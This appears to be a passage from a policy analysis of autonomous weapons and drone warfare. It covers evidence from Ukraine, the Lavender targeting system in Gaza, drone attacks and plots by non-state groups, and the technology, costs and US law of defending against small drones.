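Most of the autonomy in use in Ukraine is terminal guidance, in which a person picks the target and software completes the approach. Armies want it because a pilot may lose contact with the drone in the last seconds of flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that Ukraine had partial autonomy and that full autonomy remained an aspiration.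 She reports that Ukraine made nearly two million drones in 2024 and bought about 10,000 enhanced with AI, so nearly all of that year's supply lacked such software. The AI-enhanced share will have changed since then.

Terminal guidance can turn into autonomous targeting without anyone intending it. For example, a pilot might select a military truck, but the software could lose track of it and lock on to a nearby civilian van, so that the drone hits a target no person chose.

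Claims of full autonomy often come from people with an interest in making them. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a new Russian attack drone could search for and select targets by itself. The agency's account deserves some weight because the agency can examine captured drones, but it also has reason to stress the danger from Russian technology. Examining a drone shows at most what its software is able to do, not whether the drone used that ability in a particular attack.

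The evidence on swarms has the same weakness. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian soldiers were using software from a local company, Swarmer, that lets small groups of drones coordinate their attacks. An officer said his unit had used it more than 100 times, usually with three drones, and that a person still made the decision to strike. A soldier's description of repeated use in combat is better evidence than a company's demonstration, but it is still one user's account, with no independent measure of how well the software worked or how often it failed.

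A group of three drones is also much smaller than the autonomous forces in *Slaughterbots*, and Steckler and Tollast still considered swarming immature in 2026. The software in these accounts reduces the pilot's work during an attack. None of the accounts establishes that a drone has searched for and killed a civilian whom no person had selected.

### Mass production

The evidence about drone production is much firmer. Ukraine's defence ministry said in March 2025 that it had bought more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. President Vladimir Putin said Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones of various types in 2024.

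Governments at war have reasons to exaggerate such figures, and the Russian and Ukrainian totals count slightly different things. But even if the true numbers were half as large, both countries would still be producing or buying small armed drones on an industrial scale.

Scharre's doubt about production is therefore out of date. At least two states have now overcome the barrier that Russell identified for piloted drones. But they bought the drones mainly to fight each other's armies, and nearly all the drones need pilots. Neither country has shown that it can make millions of drones that reliably find and attack people without supervision.

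Scharre's doubt about motive is also less reassuring now. The attacks in Kherson show that soldiers can use a weapon to kill civilians even if their government did not design it for that purpose. Most of the drones used in those attacks were originally civilian products.

### Software and target lists in Gaza

The closest documented case of large-scale lethal targeting using personal data comes from Gaza, where an air force bombed people whom software had helped identify. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call described a system called Lavender. According to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), Lavender rates people in Gaza by their suspected links to Palestinian armed groups, and the military uses these ratings to label people as targets. Yuval Abraham, the journalist who led the investigation, told Democracy Now! about a list of as many as 37,000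 people.

A second tool, known as "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list and alerted the army when they entered their family homes. In *Lavender* (2024), an extract published by Longreads, an intelligence officer says that the military bombed suspected Hamas members at home "without hesitation, as a first option". Homes made good targets because people reliably return to them, but they also contained the suspects' families.

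The investigation relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that human approval had become a "rubber stamp" and that an officer might spend about 20 seconds on a target. They also said Lavender was known to make errors in about 10 per cent of cases. According to L'Orient Today's *Lavender, the AI giving bombing orders in Israel’s war on Gaza*, the military allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior Hamas member the system had marked. The officers said the military had on several occasions authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians for a senior commander, according to the copy of the investigation in the AI Incident Database.

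If one name in ten on a list of 37,000 was wrong, the list included about 3,700 people who should not have been on it. That figure leaves out most of the harm the officers described. A strike that killed the right man along with his wife and children would count as a success for the software. Greater accuracy would have spared some of the people Lavender misidentified, but it would not have protected the relatives of those it identified correctly.

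### The Israeli response and later findings

The Israeli military denied the central allegations. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes its statement that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the legal definitions. The military also rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack.

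Some of this is compatible with what the officers said, because an army can require independent checks while its officers, under pressure to produce targets, carry them out in 20 seconds. The most important dispute is about practice, and outsiders could resolve much of it if they could see how long officers spent on each name, how many names they rejected and what other evidence they consulted. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and cites the scholars Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who concluded from the reporting that "target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome of such systems".

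Most articles about Lavender repeat the +972 investigation, so the number of articles can give a false impression of how many sources confirm its claims. The investigation's witnesses were anonymous officers who gave detailed accounts and said they had used the system. Their accounts are serious evidence, but the 10 per cent error rate and the 20-second reviews still depend on them.

Later work has supported parts of the story. In September 2024, Human Rights Watch assessed four of the military's digital tools, including one that used mobile phone tracking to monitor evacuation from northern Gaza. It concluded in *Gaza* (2024) that phone location data was not accurate enough to inform military decisions, especially after the war had badly damaged Gaza's communications network. A phone's estimated position may be wrong, or its owner may have given it to somebody else, so a military relying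 on this data can strike a house that the intended target is not in.

The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an Israeli order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas-led attack on Israel, let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had continued to follow the law. The report supports the officers' account of how many civilian deaths the army would accept. It also suggests that software was only part of the explanation for those deaths, because Lavender could add a person to a target list but commanders decided how many civilians they were prepared to kill in striking that person.

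Lavender proposed people to attack, officers approved them, and aircrews or other forces carried out the strikes, so it is not an autonomous weapon system under the ordinary definition. But if officers approved its suggestions almost automatically, the software greatly influenced who died. A treaty that covers only weapons that select and attack targets after activation might not cover such a system, because a person approves each target, however briefly, before the strike.

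Russell's argument about labour focuses on the people needed to operate weapons, but an army that kills named individuals also needs analysts to decide who they are and where to find them. In Gaza, according to the officers, software did much of that work, which let the army attack far more people than its analysts could have investigated one by one. The aircraft still had human crews, so large-scale killing from a list became possible without autonomous drones, once identification was fast enough and commanders would accept the civilian deaths.

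A small group could not easily copy this. Israel had spent years collecting intelligence on Gaza's population, could track people's phones during the war and had an air force that met little resistance. An attacker who bought names and addresses from a data broker would have a much cruder list, no live information about who was at home and no comparable means of striking thousands of houses. A government that already watches its own population closely would need to add far less.

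## Attacks and plots by non-state groups

Small groups have no intelligence files or air force comparable to Israel's, but hundreds of non-state armed groups have now attacked people with drones. Researchers count these attacks mainly from public reports, and their totals differ because they define "group" and "attack" differently.

### Counting groups and attacks

The broadest count comes from ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), which records political violence around the world. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) reports that 469 non-state groups, including insurgents, militias, gangs and drug cartels, had used drones in at least one attack over the previous five years. Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025, and non-state groups operated drones in at least 17 countries that year.

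A total like this depends on how finely ACLED divides the groups. Myanmar's resistance to military rule, for instance, includes many local militias, and listing each one separately gives a much higher figure than counting the resistance as one group. A group that attacked once also counts as much towards the total as one that attacks every week.

Counts of attacks can also mislead when they combine states with non-state groups. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) used ACLED's data to count 364 drone strikes by both in 2018 and over 42,000 in 2025. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounts for roughly four in five of the strikes since 2018, and therefore for most of the rise.

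A narrower dataset is more useful here. Haugstvedt (2024), in *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets*, found 1,122 attacks with armed drones by violent non-state groups in open sources. According to HSToday's *Drones as a Terrorist Tool*, which summarises the study, the attacks took place between 2006 and 2023, and 91 per cent were in the Middle East and North Africa. The Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, carried out 431 and Islamic State 257. (HSToday assigns both figures to 2023 alone, but they look like totals for the whole period.)

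Groups with ties to Iran were responsible for 54 per cent of the attacks. Because these groups could draw on a government's help, the record is weaker evidence of what a few people could do by themselves.

The attacks have since spread. In Colombia, ACLED counted one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333, according to The Guardian. The ministry's counts for 2024 and 2025 may be higher because it hears of attacks on its own forces that never reach the news, and it may also have a lower threshold for recording an attack.

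ADF Magazine, published by the US military's Africa Command, reports nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks in Africa in 2025, almost three times the previous year's number. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) reports more than 100 cases of drone violence in three years by a single group, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the two sources define a case differently. The definition can change the count substantially. Ladd Serwat of ACLED attributes 16 drone incidents since 2024 to Islamic State's West Africa branch, of which ten were attacks and six were intelligence gathering.

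All of these counts miss attacks in places journalists rarely reach. Armies also have reasons to publicise the drones they shoot down and keep quiet about their losses, while armed groups have the opposite incentive. Counts of attacks usually leave out plots that police stop before anyone launches a drone. None of the published totals separates piloted drones from autonomous ones.

### How many people the attacks kill

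HSToday reports 494 deaths from the 1,122 attacks in Haugstvedt's dataset, or about 0.44 per attack. The true average is probably higher, because casualty information was missing for some attacks. Since 494 deaths can have come from at most 494 attacks, more than half of the recorded attacks caused no known deaths. Defenders intercepted 37 per cent of the attacks, compared with 21 per cent in an earlier version of the dataset from 2020.

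The Global Terrorism Index recorded 5,582 deaths in 2,944 terrorist incidents involving all kinds of weapons in 2025, according to Human Progress. That is about 1.9 deaths per incident, over four times the average for the drone attacks in Haugstvedt's dataset. The comparison is rough because the two datasets cover different years and select their cases differently. Drones have not made terrorism as a whole deadlier. Deaths from terrorism fell by 28 per cent in 2025, even though dozens of groups used drones in attacks for the first time that year.

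The low death tolls partly reflect the groups' choice of targets. Half of the attacks in Haugstvedt's dataset were on military targets, and a quarter had an unknown target. Among attacks with a known target, the military share was 67 per cent, little changed from about 69 per cent in the 2020 version. Haugstvedt concludes that most groups select their targets carefully and prefer well-defended ones. The Houthis are the main exception, with attacks on airports, merchant ships and private property. A group that attacks an army base will usually kill fewer people than one that attacks a crowd, so the average death toll is a poor guide to how many civilians the same drones could kill.

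Sudan shows how deadly drones can be when a non-state group has a state's weapons. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) cites ACLED's count of at least 2,670 people killed by drones there in 2025, including combatants. Deaths rose sevenfold in a year while attacks rose by 81 per cent, so the average attack killed nearly four times as many people as before. The count includes attacks by both the army and the Rapid Support Forces, a non-state group that receives drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates. The group is supplied and organised far more like an army than a terrorist cell.

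Some death tolls also include people whom drones did not kill. Lawfare, an American publication on national security, reports that African jihadist groups have moved from using drones for surveillance to arming them. One of its examples is an attack in May 2025 that killed 64 soldiers. That figure covers the whole attack and does not show how many died from drones. Counting all 64 as drone deaths could greatly overstate the drones' effect.

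### Islamic State in Iraq and Syria

Islamic State was the first non-state group to make armed drones a routine weapon. Its programme peaked during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2016 and 2017. General Raymond Thomas, who then led US Special Operations Command, said in May 2017 that the group had flown about 70 drones in one 24-hour period, with as many as 12 overhead at once. He said they had nearly halted the Iraqi advance.

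This is the best evidence against Scharre's doubt that terrorists could carry out large, coordinated attacks. But Islamic State governed cities at the time, had thousands of fighters, and could train pilots without hiding from the police. People flew the drones and chose the targets, and there is no good evidence that the aircraft coordinated with one another.

Most of the strikes did limited damage, and the Iraqi and American forces improved their defences as the battle went on. Islamic State lost Mosul in July 2017 and most of its remaining territory soon afterwards. Haugstvedt's dataset has more attacks in 2017 than in any other year until 2023, when other groups carried out many of the attacks. Islamic State's supporters elsewhere did not reproduce the programme, which suggests that it depended on holding territory as well as knowing how to use drones.

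Experience still seems to matter in drone attacks. After a recent attack on the airport in Niamey, the capital of Niger, Serwat noted that militants in an Islamic State video spoke a language more common around Lake Chad. He suggested that experienced drone operators from the group's West Africa branch might have helped the local branch, though it was not certain that the attackers had used a drone. If he is right, skilled operators were still scarce enough for one branch to borrow them from another.

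### Caracas and Homs

On 4 August 2018, two drones carrying explosives exploded near a military parade in Caracas while Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was speaking. He was unharmed, and the government said seven soldiers were injured. A little-known group that said it included soldiers claimed responsibility. In 2022 a Venezuelan court convicted several people, including an opposition legislator, whose supporters called the case political.

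The attackers had one target, Maduro, and his appearance at the parade was public, so they needed neither facial recognition nor personal data to find him. By most accounts people steered both drones, and nothing indicates that the drones coordinated. Neither drone reached Maduro. The government credited its security forces with disrupting the attack, while some witnesses described a drone flying into a building. The attack failed even though its target was one well-known man in a known place. Killing many named people would require repeated success with far less information about where they were.

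The attack on the military academy in Homs, Syria, was much deadlier. On 5 October 2023, drones struck a graduation ceremony that the cadets' families were attending. Syria's health ministry reported 89 dead, including women and children. The UN's commission of inquiry on Syria later reported at least 63 dead, 37 of them civilians. If Haugstvedt's dataset includes the attack with either death toll, the attack accounts for between 13 and 18 per cent of the deaths the dataset records over 17 years.

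The Homs attack shows that non-state groups can cause mass casualties with drones, if such a group was responsible. The Syrian army blamed armed groups with foreign backing, but nobody claimed the attack, so it is not publicly known how the drones were controlled or whether they exchanged information. The drones did not need to select particular people, because the victims had gathered in one place and the attackers apparently did not care which of them died. The attack is therefore evidence only that such groups can use drones to kill whoever is present.

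Syrian and Russian forces responded by bombarding opposition-held areas, killing and injuring hundreds of civilians over the following weeks, according to the UN commission. A group that lives among the people it says it represents has to consider such reprisals before it attempts a mass killing, but someone acting alone and far from home may not have to.

### The alleged White House plot

In June 2026, federal agents arrested five men over an alleged plan to attack an Ultimate Fighting Championship mixed martial arts event held at the White House on 14 June. According to the Justice Department's *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot to Attack*, they had obtained weapons and planned to kill government officials and others attending. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site that examined the criminal complaints, reported that the alleged plan combined explosive drones with gunmen.

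The case has since grown to eight defendants. The Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot* (2026), published on 9 July, lists two charges: conspiracy to provide material support to terrorists, and conspiracy to commit murder on federal territory and to murder a federal official. Prosecutors allege that the men began conspiring in May, recruited members in online chat groups and intended to kill President Trump, the vice-president and the Israeli prime minister, among others. Their alleged grievances varied. CNN's *19-year-old would-be attacker of UFC event sought to use drones* reports that some objected to being governed by people connected with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, while one focused on politicians who supported Israel.

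Two of the defendants pleaded not guilty on 16 July, and the judge set their trial for 14 September, according to AP's *2 charged in plot to attack the White House UFC event* (2026). The defendants are presumed innocent, and as of that hearing prosecutors had not proved any of the indictment's allegations at trial.

It is also unclear how close the men came to carrying out an attack. DroneXL found that agents had seized marked maps and guns, but that the complaints described no confirmed explosive drones and far fewer participants than the alleged plan required. The US attorney for southern Ohio said it seemed likely that at least one person had been "driving to Washington, D.C., to do something". One defendant's lawyer pointed to his client's "naivety" and "lack of sophistication". Both descriptions could be accurate, because a poorly planned attack with guns can still kill people.

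The Justice Department's account of the indictment lists drones alongside firearms, body armour and medical equipment, and does not describe any drone that would choose its own target or coordinate with others. The case is evidence that people are interested in using drones for a mass attack, but not that they can build autonomous ones.

According to the FBI, the first suspect's parents had referred him to the police. Every person who joins a plot has relatives and friends who may notice something, and investigators can find many messages in an online group. Autonomous weapons might reduce the risk of discovery by letting a plotter recruit fewer people. They would not have removed it here, since the suspect's parents could have reported him even if he had been acting alone.

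The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, describes several other recent plots in Europe, North America and Asia in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*. The plotters were individuals and small cells, mostly linked to Islamic State. One example is an alleged plot against Belgium's prime minister that Belgian authorities uncovered in October 2025. Most of the plots came to nothing, but the foundation sees growing intent. An increase in discovered plots may mean that more people are trying, or that police have begun looking for drones.

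### Guns, vehicles and simple bombs

Bruce Hoffman, a historian of terrorism, has long argued that terrorists mostly keep to guns and bombs because they know these weapons work. Scharre's comparison between crude autonomous weapons and cars driven into crowds rests on a similar idea.

Drones have so far added very little to these older methods of killing crowds. In July 2016 one man drove a lorry through crowds in Nice and killed 86 people, almost exactly the Syrian government's count for Homs. Four gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024. McVeigh's bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168. None of these attackers needed software to identify anyone. These attacks are among the worst of their kind, and most shootings and vehicle attacks kill far fewer people. Most drone attacks also kill far fewer people than the one in Homs.

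Drones let the operator attack from a distance and survive. That advantage matters a great deal to insurgents in civil wars, who need to keep fighting, and it helps explain why they have adopted drones so quickly. It matters less to attackers who expect to die or be arrested, which may be why drones remain rare in attacks on Western cities. Terrorism of every kind killed 57 people in Western countries in 2025, according to Human Progress, so one large attack could greatly increase the annual total.

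Some analysts expect simpler weapons to lose their appeal. In a March 2025 article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Don Rassler and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage predicted "a new burst of terror drone activity". They argue that the war in Ukraine has made large-scale drone attacks seem normal and has shown extremists what FPV drones can do. They also think AI-assisted targeting could make attacks more precise and damaging. The Jamestown Foundation says terrorist groups are spreading technical knowledge online, and Haugstvedt expects publicity about drones in combat to encourage more groups to adopt them.

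The first part of this forecast has held up well, since ACLED recorded 58 new groups using drones in the year the forecast was published. But the growth so far has been in ordinary armed drones, so it is not evidence that terrorists are adopting AI. In Colombia, most of the attacks were on police, soldiers and rival groups, so the rapid spread of drones there has not led to a turn to mass killing of civilians.

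### Too difficult, or not worth the trouble

No non-state group is confirmed to have used a weapon that selected and attacked a person by itself, let alone many such weapons at once. The record covers well over a thousand attacks and hundreds of groups, so the lack of a confirmed case suggests that autonomous attacks have not been both easy and useful. If they had been, some group with money and few scruples would probably have tried one and boasted about it.

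The future risk depends on why such attacks have not happened. If they are too difficult, better and cheaper software could make them possible within a few years. If groups do not want them, because guns serve their purpose or because they prefer to control whom they kill, better software will have much less effect. There is some evidence for each explanation. The failure in Caracas and the apparent shortage of experienced operators in the Sahel suggest that such attacks are difficult, while Haugstvedt's finding that most groups prefer military targets suggests that they do not want to carry them out.

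The record is also short. Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement, carried out the first attack in Haugstvedt's dataset in 2006, and the next did not come until 2014. By 2017 Islamic State was flying dozens of armed drones a day over Mosul. A forecast made in 2013 from the single earlier incident would have been badly wrong four years later. Autonomy could increase just as suddenly, and the first cases might go unrecognised because wreckage often does not show how a weapon found its target.

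But Islamic State's experience in Mosul also suggests that a jump in the number of drones would not necessarily lead to mass killing. The group had carried out hundreds of drone attacks, wanted to kill civilians and, for a time, held territory, yet it killed far more people with guns and bombs than with drones. Replacing its pilots with software would not have made each drone more destructive.

Groups that governments already supply are probably the most likely to obtain autonomous weapons first. The Houthis and the Rapid Support Forces, which did not have to develop a drone industry from nothing, have carried out some of the most ambitious attacks on record. ADF Magazine reports that the Houthis are in turn helping al-Shabaab and Islamic State's Somali branch to develop drones. If states begin giving autonomous weapons to their allies, those allies could likewise pass knowledge and equipment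 to groups that no government intended to arm.

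## Defending against small drones

Scharre expected countermeasures to keep small drones from becoming weapons of mass destruction, while Russell said he knew of no effective ones. There is now more public evidence, mostly from American military bases, warships and large sporting events. Defenders who have prepared a particular place can stop most drones when only a few arrive at a time, but nobody has shown that they could do the same for a whole city.

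### Noticing, deciding and stopping

A defender has to notice a drone, decide whether it is hostile and stop it, sometimes within a minute or two. *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a July 2026 study by the US Congressional Budget Office, explains that small drones fly low and slowly and can look like birds or swaying trees. Counter-drone systems therefore combine sensors such as radar, radio receivers and cameras. More sensitive equipment produces more false alarms. The US Government Accountability Office warned in 2022 that birds, power lines and LED lights could cause false detections.

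Defenders who detect a drone must still decide whether it is hostile, and both missing a threat and firing on a friendly aircraft can be deadly. In January 2024, a drone hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and injuring 40. According to the military investigation cited by CNAS, the crew on duty had a radar contact but dismissed it as, among other things, "possibly birds or trash". Later, during the fighting in the Red Sea, American forces made the opposite mistake and shot down one of their own fighter jets.

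Defenders can stop a drone by interfering with its radio link, catching it in a net, or hitting it with a projectile or another drone. Each method carries risks over a crowd. A disabled drone and whatever it was carrying can fall on people, as can a projectile that misses. Radio interference can disrupt other people's communications and navigation.

Physical barriers avoid most of these dangers. Light mesh structures are a military equivalent of Scharre's chicken wire. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that they cost under $400,000 each and considers them suitable for a hangar or a bunker but not for a large populated area.

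### Results in combat

*Countering the Swarm*, by Stacie Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell for CNAS in 2025, is the most detailed public study of defence against drones in combat. They examined a decade of Pentagon spending and two recent campaigns, and ran an exercise about a war over Taiwan. They covered only American forces overseas, because defending the United States itself involves more agencies and tighter legal limits.

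Between October 2023 and February 2024, a US Army brigade defending eight bases in the Middle East shot down 93 of about 115 drones, or roughly 80 per cent. Most of the soldiers involved were not air defence specialists. CNAS calls the result impressive but the threat modest, since the drones usually came one or two at a time. The result is good evidence about small attacks on prepared bases but not about large attacks, because a defence that copes with two drones at once may not cope with many more.

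American forces shot down an estimated 480 Houthi drones in the Red Sea between November 2023 and January 2025. Only 18 per cent of the Houthis' attacks caused damage, mainly to merchant ships. The campaign is a less direct test of drone defence, because the Houthis also fired missiles and the United States and Britain were bombing their weapons on the ground. The defending warships also had some of the most expensive air defences in the world.

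Combat experience matters because official trials can be misleading. Pettyjohn and Campbell found that counter-drone prototypes which had easily beaten imitation enemy drones in American tests failed against real ones in the Middle East, which they blame on unrealistic testing. In their own exercise, the organisers scripted the Chinese attacks and asked American teams to plan a defence, so the conclusion that China's drones would outstrip those defences is an expert judgement.

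The 2026 war with Iran tested defences more severely. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) cites an Associated Press analysis of strikes claimed by Iran or militias it backs. By the end of August, more than 115 drone or missile strikes had damaged or destroyed structures at 26 military bases and other sites containing American equipment. The analysis does not separate drones from missiles, and it cannot give a success rate without the number of failed attacks. But it shows that a state can get many weapons past well-funded defences.

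### Protecting an event

A football match is much easier to protect than a city. It takes place at a known location for a few hours, and the authorities can ban drones from the surrounding airspace, so any drone that appears is at least violating the ban. The police can also concentrate trained officers and equipment there, then send them to another match afterwards.

The 2026 World Cup was the largest recent example. The United States hosted 78 matches in 11 cities, and a White House official said every match had counter-drone protection, according to ABC News' *All 78 World Cup matches have counter-drone technology* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that drone operators who entered the restricted airspace risked penalties of up to $100,000, confiscation and criminal charges.

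By 29 June, the FBI had seized over 500 of the more than 1,000 drones detected since the start of the World Cup (AFP, *More than 1,000 drones detected since start of World Cup*, 2026). By the end of the tournament, it had detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter the restricted zones and seized more than 700 (Putman, *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*, 2026). Los Angeles accounted for 59 of the seizures (ABC7 Los Angeles, *59 drones were seized by authorities in LA during World Cup*, 2026).

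The FBI's director, Patel (2026), in *Trump put on a security masterclass for FIFA World Cup*, wrote of 78 matches with "zero incidents". He was praising his own agency's work, but there is no public evidence that anyone attempted a drone attack on a match. Police found large numbers of unauthorised drones and seized many of them, but without a known attempt, it is unclear how well they would have stopped an attack. The published totals leave out any drones the sensors missed.

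The World Cup figures also show that a count of "threats" can be misleading. If nearly all of the 1,600 drones belonged to careless or curious people, an officer who treated every detection as an attack would almost always have been wrong. Facial recognition has the same problem when very few people in a crowd are on the watchlist. For drones, the problem is more serious outside a restricted zone, where most flights are legal. In December 2024, more than a million drones were registered in the United States, and thousands fly on any given day, according to Newsweek.

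Some protection has nothing to do with equipment, such as the parents' tip to the police in the alleged White House plot that June.

### Protecting a city

The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of defending one military base five miles long and five miles wide. A full defence, with several kinds of sensor and several ways of stopping drones, would cost about $74 million to buy and install and $5 million a year to support. The equipment would last four or five years. If all of it needed replacing after five, the average cost would be about $20 million a year. Assigning extra soldiers to operate it around the clock would add $6.6 million a year.

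The estimated cost rises in proportion to the number of sites, because equipment at one base cannot protect a distant one. Defending 100 bases would initially cost about $7.4 billion. Equipping all 824 US military installations at the same price would cost about $61 billion, not including civilian sites such as schools, railway stations and markets. Less equipment could be enough for many bases. The cheapest option in the study costs about $1 million, but it protects a much smaller area and relies on one type of equipment.

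Scaling up the cost of defending a base to the area of a city would not give a reliable estimate. The Congressional Budget Office assumed ideal conditions for every system, but a city has tall buildings, heavy radio traffic and people under almost every possible interception, where falling debris could hurt them. Some defences that an army would accept around a remote base might therefore be unusable in a city at any price.

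Russell's objection that defensive drones would have to be stationed almost everywhere is strongest when an attacker does not care who dies. A government can protect a parliament, a stadium or a parade, but such an attacker can strike somewhere else. An attacker who wants to kill particular people has fewer places to choose from. Protecting the homes and workplaces of a few officials is feasible, but doing so for thousands of people on a list would be nearly as hard as protecting a city.

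### What the price comparison leaves out

Discussions of drone defence often compare the price of an interceptor with the price of the drone it destroys, and the interceptor is usually much more expensive. CNAS lists ammunition and interceptors costing from $80 for a cannon round to nearly $6 million for a naval missile. It finds that most of the counter-drone weapons the Pentagon is buying cost far more per shot than the drones they would hit.

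When deciding whether to take a single shot, the defender should compare the cost of the interceptor with the loss it is likely to prevent. The price of the drone hardly matters. If *L* is the value of what is at risk, *p* the chance that the drone would destroy it, and *e* the chance that the interceptor works, firing saves *p* × *e* × *L* on average. Firing is worthwhile if that exceeds the cost of the interceptor.

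If a drone has a 50% chance of destroying a $40 million aircraft, firing a $500,000 interceptor that works 80% of the time prevents an average of $16 million in losses, 32 times the interceptor's cost. This is true whether the drone cost $500 or $50,000. According to CNAS, Navy leaders made a similar argument about the Red Sea, stressing that the cost ratio mattered less than protecting ships and sailors. The case for firing is even stronger when the target is a crowd, provided that the interception does not endanger the crowd.

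False alarms can make interceptors cost more than they save. If only one in 100 objects the defender fires at is a real attacker, the defender spends $50 million on interceptors to save an average of $16 million. This leaves out the damage from the 99 mistaken shots, which over a city could include injuries and grounded flights. Better identification may therefore save more money than a cheaper interceptor.

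The price ratio matters more in a long campaign, when the defender may run out of interceptors. The Navy used over a billion dollars' worth in the Red Sea, and its civilian head described the remaining stocks as "dangerously low". A terrorist group is unlikely to sustain a campaign like that, so the defender spends most of its money keeping equipment and staff ready at many places for an attack that may never come. The Congressional Budget Office's study, which deliberately left out the price of drones, shows how large that expense can be even without an attack.

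### Who may stop a drone in the United States

Until recently, an American police officer who jammed or shot down a drone risked breaking federal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that intercepting a drone's signals could violate wiretapping laws, taking control of it could violate computer crime laws, and destroying it could count as destroying an aircraft. In 2018 Congress exempted the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security from these laws when protecting certain sites. The defence and energy departments also had their own powers, but local police did not.

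The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, let the two federal departments act against drones more generally to enforce the law and protect the public. It also gave state, local, tribal and territorial police forces and prison agencies the power to stop drones that pose a credible threat to people, public gatherings, critical infrastructure or prisons. National law enforcement and public safety associations had urged congressional leaders to include these powers, arguing that they would close "longstanding operational gaps".

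The U.S. Code section *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* lets trained officers track a drone, warn its operator, disrupt or take over its controls, confiscate it and, if necessary, destroy it. They may use only technologies that six federal agencies have approved, and must report within 48 hours of stopping a drone. The local powers expire at the end of 2031 unless Congress renews them. Private companies that own stadiums or power stations do not get these powers, though the Attorney General must advise Congress on whether infrastructure owners need them.

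An interim US rule that took effect on 1 July 2026 sets out how officers qualify to counter drones. The federal government justified the rule partly by saying that its own resources were insufficient, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). Officers who only detect drones and warn operators can qualify online. Those who stop drones must hold a drone pilot's certificate and complete a two-week residential course, usually at the FBI's training centre in Huntsville, Alabama.

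Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2026), an officer must have a present reason to think that a particular drone is dangerous before stopping it. Repeated unauthorised flights at the same place are not enough by themselves. The officer must choose the least disruptive method that will work, and may not act if stopping the drone would endanger the public more than the drone does. This standard is sensible for a city, but officers must make a careful judgement in very little time.

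Few officers are yet legally allowed to make that judgement. The centre gave priority to World Cup host cities, and by 1 July 2026 it had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, in a country with thousands of police forces. In *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) support the common curriculum but call the single training site an unnecessary bottleneck. The rule already allows the Attorney General to approve other sites.

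### Rules for drones and their operators

Other American measures are meant to reduce the number of suspicious flights that police have to assess. In June 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was considering a process for restricting drones near certain fixed sites (Ryan 2026, *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure*). Such restrictions would give more places some of the advantages of a stadium with closed airspace.

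Remote identification, a radio broadcast of a drone's identity and position, also helps police trace and warn its operator. The SAFER SKIES provisions specifically allow officers to use it for warnings. It is most useful with careless or lost operators, since an attacker has little reason to cooperate. A missing broadcast does not prove bad intentions, because equipment can fail and some owners may not know the rules.

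The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has restricted foreign-made drones through its Covered List, which names communications equipment that the government considers a national security risk. Holland & Knight reported in July 2026 that the FCC was preparing further measures on parts from companies on the list, and described an "unrelenting focus" on limiting the import, marketing and use of foreign drones. These restrictions may reduce the risk of spying or of dependence on a hostile supplier, but they offer much less protection against an attacker inside the country, who could misuse an American drone just as easily.

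### Objections from aviation, industry and privacy advocates

Letting more people disrupt radio signals near airports and homes creates its own risks. The FCC changed its rules on radio spectrum and equipment to support the new police powers. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked it to reconsider four of these decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). Crenshaw and Roberti support the police powers but want safeguards against harmful interference with lawful communications.

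The government replies that the system includes safeguards. The FCC and the FAA help decide which technologies the police may use, and officers must weigh the harm of disrupting communications and endangering aircraft when deciding whether to act. The police must also notify the FAA within five minutes of activating a counter-drone system. In November 2026 the Department of Transportation added a process for federal agencies to evaluate and deploy counter-drone equipment together while limiting the risk to civil aviation. These precautions are substantial, but a nearby aircraft could be endangered before the FAA is notified, so safety depends heavily on the planning that the rule requires before an operation.

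The civil liberties objection is that fear of drones can be used to justify surveillance of the general public. In an article republished by Techdirt in July 2026, privacy lawyer Anne Toomey McKenna argued that much of the spending on surveillance for the World Cup was "done in the name of preventing harm from unauthorized drone use". She called it the most heavily surveilled World Cup ever, with governments and companies monitoring visitors' faces, movements and devices.

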